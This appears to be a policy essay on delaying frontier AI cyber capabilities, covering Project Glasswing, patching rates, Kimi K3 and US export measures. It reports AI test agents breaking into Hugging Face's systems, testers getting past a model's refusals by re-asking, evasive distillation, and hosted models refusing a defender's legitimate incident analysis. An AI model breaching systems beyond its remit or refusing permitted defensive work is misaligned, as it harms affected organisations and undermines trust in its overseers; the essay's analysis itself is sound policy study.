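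Her argument does not apply to a government's goal of preserving a technological lead, which she calls a "frontier target". Export controls can limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand GPUs, even though they cannot stop someone from running eight in a basement. She also does not apply it to loss of control, in which the danger comes from the model itself. Societies have often adapted to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people.

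### What adaptation involves

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds, according to when it takes effect. "Avoidance" makes a harmful use less likely, "defence" makes it less likely to succeed, and "remedy" limits the damage if it does. If criminals might use a model to attack a hospital, the police can become more likely to catch the criminals, software companies can patch the flaws they would exploit, and the hospital can keep backups so it can keep treating patients after a break-in.

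Only part of this work needs access to a frontier model. A hospital can practise working without its computers before anyone knows which flaw an attacker will use. Early access to a strong model is most useful for finding unknown flaws before attackers do, which is mainly a form of defence. So a delay can also help organisations that never get to use the withheld model, as long as they know it exists and prepare.

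Bernardi and colleagues also point out that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. A model that won't discuss virology is less useful to terrorists, but also to students and vaccine researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, discuss this drawback in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They don't rule out such interventions, but they want a stronger justification for each of these features.

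Kapoor and Narayanan worry mainly that restrictions would escalate. If open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, a government serious about denial would have to restrict the publication of weights and even paid access to capable models. It would probably need a licensing system, and the next dangerous technology would bring demands for another. Kapoor and Narayanan also think relying on one chokepoint is brittle, because a single breakthrough in training could make it useless. They would rather pay experts to find and report flaws, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and help schools, hospitals and small agencies test their own defences.

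They concede that the US government is bad at building resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting a few AI companies takes only an order from the president. This is a serious problem for their position, because resilience is cheaper only if someone provides it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that defenders have coped with powerful bug-finding tools before. Fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. They are free to download and are now used mainly for defense. But a fuzzer usually leaves its user with a crash to investigate, whereas Mythos Preview can also write an exploit, which is much more useful to an unskilled attacker. In wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, it found a flaw and wrote an exploit that would let an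 attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and reported that the model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Breakthrough*, the company did not plan to release the model for general use, but wanted to use it to develop safeguards for later models of the same class.

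The reason, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026, was that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Safeguards are especially hard to design for cybersecurity because a defender and an attacker looking for the same flaw may make exactly the same request.

Independent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) indicate that the model was unusual. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July, lists Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing in 2023.

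In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's tests don't settle this because they measure whether a model can carry out an attack, which is a different skill. Mozilla's experience is more relevant. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Part of that difference may come from how hard Mozilla looked. Anthropic also acknowledges that public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

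Even if Anthropic was right about its model, it did not control other companies' models. AISI saw a comparably large jump from another company in the same month. The length of the buffer therefore depended on the least careful developer of a similar model.

### Who got access

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it. The programme had about 50 partners, and those named at the launch included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. That suggests the partners used the model through Anthropic's own service and did not hold the weights. If so, Anthropic could cut off anyone who misused it.

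Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partner organisations in over 15 countries, including companies in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with such organisations makes sense, because one fix in a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and the project's roughly 200 organisations are at most 0.1% of that number.

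Adding partners also gives outsiders more ways to gain access. If each organisation had, say, an independent 1% chance of letting someone misuse its access, going from 50 organisations to 200 would raise the chance of at least one failure from about 39% to 87%. Such a failure would be less serious than a leak of the weights, since Anthropic could close the account once it noticed the misuse.

Anthropic's decision was a mild intervention by Kapoor and Narayanan's standards. Anthropic was guarding against harms that had not happened, and it kept a useful tool from innocent people, but no government ordered the decision and Anthropic could reverse it at any time. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing "important but insufficient". The arrangement, however, left a private company to decide whose software to protect first.

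In May, Anthropic said it looked forward to a general release of models in Claude Mythos Preview's class once it had much stronger safeguards, and on 2 June it was still working on them. It expected many other AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and warned that these companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

### How long the buffer lasts

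The best available measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

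Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one index of general capability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. In October, it reported in *Open-weight models* that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on a separate index of cyber skills.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
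|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has widened again since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. All the estimates may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers tune their models to do well on them. If this applied to Epoch AI's general index, four months would become nearly eight. The analysis also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers sometimes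 use open models through outside providers that serve them badly.

If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months from 7 April, one would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. But AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's jump. A developer that has matched small improvements in four months may need longer to match a large one. Epoch AI's October result doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview roughly six or seven months before mid-October, but an index score can hide large differences in particular skills.

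### Why the lag differs from the time attackers need

The lag is the time between one model's release and another's. Defenders need to know how long they have between getting access to a capability and facing an attacker who can use it. That period can be much shorter or longer than the lag.

Defenders do not all start at the same time. The first Glasswing partners started in April and the second group in June. If an equivalent model had appeared in early August, the second group would have had only two months. A hospital outside the programme can't fix flaws in software it buys, so it can't start until the supplier sends a patch. If the patch arrives late, the hospital may have no time left to install it before an equivalent model appears.

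Attackers don't necessarily need a frontier-level model. An open-weight model from last year may be enough to break into a school running old, unpatched software, so the school's buffer may already have ended. AISI's ranges are more like a neglected network than a well-defended one, because they have no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a bank with a good security team, a criminal may need considerably more than a model that matches Mythos Preview on a test. Such a match can also be uneven. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it followed the same path only as far as step 11 and then stalled.

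Getting an open-weight model ready for an attack seems to take little time or money. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved reliably, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Opus 4.5, released only five months earlier, cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Toner's argument concerns the cost of training a model rather than using one, but both costs are falling. An attacker who can trick a closed model into helping may not have to wait for an open-weight one.

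Patching also takes time, and it can alert attackers. Once a maintainer publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack people who have not updated. Software companies therefore usually delay publishing the details of a flaw, by convention until 90 days after its discovery or about 45 days after the patch, whichever comes first. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Two weeks plus 45 days is 59 days, or nearly half of a four-month buffer. A maintainer who first heard of a flaw in the tenth week would still be waiting for users to update when the buffer ended. This estimate is optimistic because the average can include only flaws that have been patched.

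### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Some partners fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla patched all 271 of its Firefox flaws, and a release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. But Anthropic's updates in May and June did not include the total number of flaws its partners had fixed, so they don't show how typical Mozilla was.

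There are better figures for open-source software. Anyone can read its code, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic scans this code with its models, pays outside security firms to check some of the results, and reports flaws to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the public count for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and maintainers had patched 97 of those flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026). These figures cover all of Anthropic's models and flaws of every severity.

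The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The patched share is low partly because many of the reports are recent. But even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, at least 60% of those flaws would still have had no patch known to Anthropic more than five months later.

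The number of dangerous flaws waiting for a patch is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. On the other hand, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, and Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports from that process. Some of the rest were flaws that other people had already reported, but Anthropic says many were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them.

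Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the figures in about September for VulnCheck, a company that sells information on vulnerabilities. Anthropic's dashboard then showed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger behind it listed only 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Infrequent updates to the ledger may explain some of the difference. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. The early claim of more than 10,000 serious flaws may be inflated in the same way, although the partners' ratings didn't necessarily come from Claude.

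Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people are evidently finding the same flaws, and some of them may be attackers. Leaving a finding in Anthropic's queue for months therefore puts everyone who uses the software at risk.

Open-source maintainers cannot keep up with the reports. Several told Anthropic that they had very little capacity to spare, and some asked it to slow down. They were already dealing with many poor bug reports written by AI. Companies using Claude Security on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week in open source. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies' ability to fix their own code without going through volunteers. The counts may cover flaws of different severity, but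 they suggest that having engineers available to fix flaws matters more than having the strongest model to find them.

A patch protects only those who install it. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show whether users have widely installed the fixes, and its dashboard includes neither installation figures nor an estimate of how many attacks the patches prevented. Both are hard to measure, but without them it is unknown how much the delay benefits a hospital or a water company.

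### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects vulnerability reports from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates the repairs (White House, 2026). The project carries out an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, according to SecurityWeek. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, names the Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA as Gold Eagle's managers, and notes that private companies and some states are setting up similar arrangements.

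Gold Eagle could prevent a lot of duplicated work. Cybersecurity Dive says the government wants to spread the people and AI tools looking for flaws across as much software as possible, so that they don't all search the same programs. Maintainers could also benefit from receiving one checked report of a flaw instead of five unchecked ones. At the launch, the White House said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise reports, but The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* found that the announcement gave few details about how the system would work.

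Gold Eagle's timing and funding limit what it can do. It opened three to four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which would use up most or all of a four-month buffer. The White House described it as using the government's existing authorities and resources, which suggests it brought little new money. A clearinghouse that sorts reports faster won't produce many more patches unless someone also pays people to write them.

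More delay would not have solved this problem by itself. At the rates between May and November, open-source maintainers would have produced about 100 more patches in another month, while Anthropic would have sent them over 600 more reports. Doubling the number of people fixing flaws might have added as many patches every month without keeping the model from anyone. A longer delay is more useful to companies like Mozilla, which can repair their own software quickly, and to customers who need time to install the repairs.

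## Kimi K3 and restrictions on weights anyone can download

In July 2026, a Chinese company published Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, for anyone to download. Anthropic had been able to hold back Mythos Preview because it controlled the weights, but the American government had no such control over Kimi K3. Over the following months, officials considered at least six ways to restrict models like it. None could retrieve copies already downloaded, so the options differ mainly in which users they could affect.

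### American policy before Kimi K3

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on whether the government should restrict the publication of powerful models' weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) came out the following July, after a public consultation that drew 332 comments. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for action and keep enough expert staff to judge the results. That evidence would include how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the risks grew, the government could then restrict access.

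NTIA acknowledged that this approach has a weakness, because evidence that a capability is dangerous may appear only after someone has built, or even published, a model that has it. A restriction would come too late for a published model.

The first export control on weights came on 13 January 2025, when the Commerce Department added entry 4E091 to its list of controlled exports to cover the weights of certain advanced closed models. As Gomes points out, the rule excluded models whose weights were public. That made it more lenient than the 1996 encryption rules, which kept a program controlled however widely it had spread. The exclusion was sensible, since a licence requirement doesn't stop people from downloading a file that is already online, but it also let a developer escape the control by publishing a model's weights.

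The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a study of whom restrictions on models slow down.

In a directive of 12 June 2026, the department imposed a much harsher control on two closed models, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers worldwide. Nobody could carry out a similar order for a model whose weights had already been published.

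### Moonshot's release

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and began selling access the same day. Within days it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

Moonshot AI conceded in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But the gap was small. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 came second to Fable 5 in one test of office work done by AI agents and beat Claude Opus 4.8 in another. In cybersecurity, The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* puts K3 far behind the leading Western models. K3 was therefore a bigger problem for a government trying to preserve a technological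 lead than for someone worried about hacking.

Moonshot AI's licence for the weights lets anyone copy, change and share them for free. Very successful products have to display the model's name. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This requirement gives Moonshot some control over the largest companies hosting K3, and a government could block these agreements.

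Moonshot sold access to K3 for eleven days before releasing the weights. A government with authority over the company could have prevented the release during that time. The American government had no such authority, and it made its first public accusation against Moonshot only five days before the release.

### What the hardware requirement limits

Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) joined by very fast connections. Commey concludes that for anyone without such equipment, being able to download the model is still far from being able to use it. But Moonshot recommends 64 for efficiency, as the GPU rental company Hyperstack explains, and K3 runs on fewer. Soon after the release, a user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that K3 worked on sixteen Nvidia H200 chips in two servers, and said that a single server with eight newer B300 chips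 should also be enough.

The hardware requirement limits mass use far more than occasional use. The sixteen chips produced about 147 tokens a second across 54 simultaneous requests, or roughly 12,700 thousand-token answers a day. Renting them at an illustrative $3 an hour per chip would cost about $1,150 a day. Someone who wanted a few thousand answers about a pathogen could get them within a day. Running ten thousand automated hackers at once would take nearly 3,000 chips at the same settings, although the user thought the hardware could handle more requests.

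A person who buys answers from a host needs no chips. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, so 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost about $45, plus a little for the questions. The host can log those requests and close the account. K3's size therefore pushes people with little money towards hosts, where authorities have some chance of finding them. It does not stop a state or a well-funded criminal group from running the model itself. It also prices out a small hospital that wants to keep its data on its own machines.

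Smaller versions weaken this limit. Quantising K3 to two bits per weight would shrink it to about 0.7 TB, small enough to fit in one server with eight H200s, though its answers would probably get worse. Thunder Compute, another GPU rental company, says users have already made quantised versions, but it still considers K3 impossible to run on consumer hardware. Even at one bit per weight, the model would take up 350 GB.

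Distillation can shrink a model much further. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also published six smaller models distilled from it. Anyone could do the same with K3, since the licence allows it and Moonshot couldn't cut off a developer running K3 on its own chips. A version small enough for a gaming computer would lose much of K3's ability, perhaps including most of its skill at long tasks, but it might keep narrower knowledge. A government that relies on K3's size to contain it would have to reconsider each time a good small version appeared.

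### The distillation dispute

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), originally a report by The Next Web, quotes his post on X. He described an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used others in Thailand, probably for training.

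Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* also credits the company's own architecture, along with better training methods and data, and reports an efficiency improvement of about 2.5 times over the previous generation. Both sides have an interest in their version, but both could be partly right, because a model with a better architecture can learn more from any training data, including another company's model outputs.

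Which restrictions would work depends partly on where K3's quality came from. If it came mostly from distillation, American developers could slow K3's successors by guarding their interfaces against it. Better safeguards would make little difference if the quality came mostly from architecture and computing power.

In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, the maker of the GLM models. That is about twelve times as many as it had earlier attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Distillation may have increased, or Anthropic may have got better at detecting it. OpenAI also reported disrupting an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas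 computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's countermeasures against distillation. Several protect the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which can be more useful for training another model than the answer alone. Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which could help them extract the reasoning, and blocked older models from accessing the reasoning of newer ones. It also built a two-stage detector for bulk extraction. Suspected distillers face bans, lower usage limits, and charges for some requests that return nothing useful.

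Anthropic says these measures cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts. It says the detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to customers, the detector could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 in every million. The company acknowledged this kind of disruption, lost revenue and high engineering costs.

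These are the company's own figures, but reporting on the Chinese developers provides some further evidence. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blamed better safeguards against distillation for the delay. Another source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. If these anonymous accounts are right, both companies had been relying on distillation to some degree, though that doesn't show how much distillation contributed to K3.

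The same report says that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Anthropic had warned that distillers would move to less protected services, and had urged other American companies to adopt similar defences. But those defences can't protect a model with published weights, because someone who distils it on private hardware sends no requests that its developer could detect.

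### The measures Washington considered

The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, drawing on Axios reporting, says that the Commerce Department drafted rules in the summer of 2025, a year before K3 appeared, to protect American supply chains from Chinese open models. Advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked the rules. K3's release and White House staff changes helped the supporters of restrictions regain influence.

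The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times account of the debate that followed, which involved the president's chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. They discussed options including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

| Measure | Users or companies it could reach | Users or companies it would miss |
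|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on a developer | Companies that pay the developer or sign agreements with it | Anyone who runs a copy without dealing with the developer |
| Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist | American suppliers to the developer | Everyone who already has the weights |
| Limits on cloud hosting | American cloud companies and their customers | Users with their own chips or a foreign host |
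| Procurement rules | Federal agencies and their contractors | The rest of the market |
| Security warnings | Banks, hospitals and other firms that avoid regulatory risk | Less cautious companies and criminals |
| A duty to disclose use | American companies that care about their reputation | Foreign users and anyone willing to conceal their use |

Sanctions on Moonshot could affect existing copies of K3 because its licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with the company, and sanctions would probably prevent American hosts from doing so. Smaller hosts and private users don't need an agreement, so they might continue as before. An Entity List entry would affect existing copies even less, because it restricts what American companies can supply to Moonshot, but it could hinder the training of the next model.

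Limits on cloud hosting could do the most to contain K3, because it needs so much hardware. Officials considered banning dealings with the developers, and also making American companies that host Chinese models liable and subject to security requirements. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that scaring off the largest cloud companies would drive startups to "sketchier providers". Those providers might keep worse records and respond less readily to the police, so an overly strict rule could make misuse harder to detect. Ball described a middle course, in which the government would create just enough regulatory risk to deter regulated companies. Security warnings could deter companies too, but mainly careful ones, which are also the least likely to misuse a model.

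Zhou describes two proposals to restrict procurement. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models and software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill names ten Chinese developers and extends its ban to models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. Relabelling a model would therefore not legally avoid the ban, but enforcement would depend on recognising derivatives, and current tests often fail on merged or distilled models. Federal agencies already use Chinese models. In September, Reuters found a federal website that let people search proposed regulations with a model from Alibaba.

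The disclosure duty was the newest idea. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report of 20 November, says officials had discussed requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and the company behind the programming tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi. The chairs of two House committees had already written to all three companies.

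Airbnb replied that it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through American providers and keeps the data separate. That should stop Chinese companies from seeing customers' data, but it doesn't remove the dependence on Chinese developers that some officials fear. A disclosure requirement would at least show the government how widespread that dependence is.

Most of these measures would affect law-abiding American businesses. They could help a government get those businesses to buy American models, but they would do little to keep a dangerous capability from a small hostile group. Limits on cloud hosting are a partial exception, because they could make the necessary hardware harder to rent.

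### What the government adopted

After technology companies protested, the administration backed away from the harshest options and turned to making American open models more competitive. The two procurement bans were still proposals in mid-October. On 20 November, Reuters reported that officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, and it was unclear whether the disclosure idea had much support.

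The government did adopt a rule on computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* describes the interim rule, which the Commerce Department announced on 16 November and which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need permission to sell advanced American chips to overseas data centres that let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips or 330 of the company's more advanced ones. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for some American companies. Guidance of 1 December gave operators that already served Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

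The rule does almost nothing to restrict K3, because sixteen H200s are far below the threshold and the rule does not cover published weights. In January 2026 the same department had made it easier to sell H200s to approved customers in China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

The rule is a form of prevention aimed at K3's successors. Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. According to Reuters' sources, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all access to overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then appear around the middle of 2027. Z.AI and DeepSeek may be less affected because they have been working with Huawei to use Chinese chips.

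Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term, but that the shift to Chinese chips could make China's AI industry less vulnerable later. The encryption controls had a similar drawback, because they helped foreign suppliers grow. A government might accept this drawback to gain another year's lead.

Enforcement is also uncertain. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk explains that the Commerce Department's lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that the department had no authority to license computing power abroad. The department now claims that authority. China's foreign ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two countries and threatened to respond.

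### Security, competition and commercial motives

The security argument for restrictions is partly that released weights cannot be recalled and that users can remove their safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) discusses both problems, which apply to open models in general. Chinese models also raise worries about hidden backdoors and dependence on a rival country. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, says that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own equipment. That is plausible for a backdoor that changes what the model writes, such as one that adds a flaw to code.

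Opponents of restrictions argue that open models increase competition and help defenders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and for dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims. It suggests focusing on the firms that provide access to models, because these firms are often better placed to prevent misuse. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push governments, universities and startups abroad towards Chinese models, because many of them can't afford to rely on closed ones. This is a good objection to restricting American developers, but it has little bearing on restricting Chinese models inside the United States.

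Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a position between the two. It argues that a ban is a terrible idea but that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks, as developers of closed models would. Such a duty has to apply before publication, while the developer can still change or withhold the model. An American law could impose this duty on Meta far more easily than on Moonshot.

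Both camps also have money at stake. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, were planning to go public when they urged the government to restrict Chinese rivals. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other organisations warned in an industry letter against broad restrictions. OpenAI later signed an open letter opposing regulation of open-weight models, although the Times reported that it was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese ones. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role to play and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

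These motives are a reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't make the claims false. The commercial stakes are large. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese. Reuters attributes the growth of Chinese models among American companies mainly to low prices and adequate quality.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most concrete evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the site's production systems. OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

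Commey recounts how Hugging Face's security team used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, reconstruct what had happened, and find out which credentials were affected. The team first tried leading models through commercial services, but the models refused requests that contained real attack commands and exploit code, apparently because their safeguards treated the material as an attempted attack. The team then finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept the evidence from reaching another AI company.

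The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct a defender during an emergency, which is a disadvantage of relying on hosted models. How often this happens is unknown. Hugging Face did not name the services that refused, and nobody has tested whether other hosted models would have helped or how quickly a provider could have granted an exemption. Hugging Face also distributes open models, so it has an interest in the case for them.

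The incident also doesn't show that publishing more weights would have prevented the attack. The intruder was an internal model with weakened safeguards, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the risks of ordinary access through a paid service. Hugging Face needed a capable model on its own machines, which doesn't require public weights. Commey suggests that a developer could give vetted defenders a private copy, or that a hosted service could offer them an emergency mode with close logging. But GLM-5.2 was available immediately because Z.AI had published it, and a small organisation might wait a long time for a private copy.

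Restrictions on Chinese models could therefore leave defenders worse off if nothing replaces those models. The FIREWALL Act would allow limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, which might cover a federal team investigating a similar attack. The team would still need to have a suitable model and the hardware to run it before the attack began.

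## The argument that some models could not be contained

Officials debating Kimi K3 could accept measures that missed some users, because nobody had shown that a few unsupervised copies could cause a catastrophe. Barnett argues that if a few unsupervised copies of a model could cause one, containing that model could be prohibitively difficult, so governments would need to stop anyone from training it.

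### From training to inference

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm itself or substantially help someone build a model that can. He also includes any model that someone could modify to do either. The definition therefore covers a model that has never harmed anyone but could automate AI research.

Barnett's argument starts from the difference in hardware between training and inference. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, and relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. To stop such training, governments could agree to limit the computing power used in any one run. They would move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, track new chips from the few factories that make them, and restrict research that could undermine the limit. People could keep using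 existing models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

After a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, a limit on training no longer controls it, because it can run on a few GPUs. The developer could delete it but, as with any model, could not prove to other governments that every copy was gone. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training process wouldn't prove this, because someone might have extracted the weights through a side channel, such as small changes in a chip's power use. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider.

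Barnett therefore thinks that creating such a model should lead, at a minimum, to monitoring of the developer's inference and surveillance to catch anyone taking the weights out. These measures would still miss a copy removed before the surveillance began.

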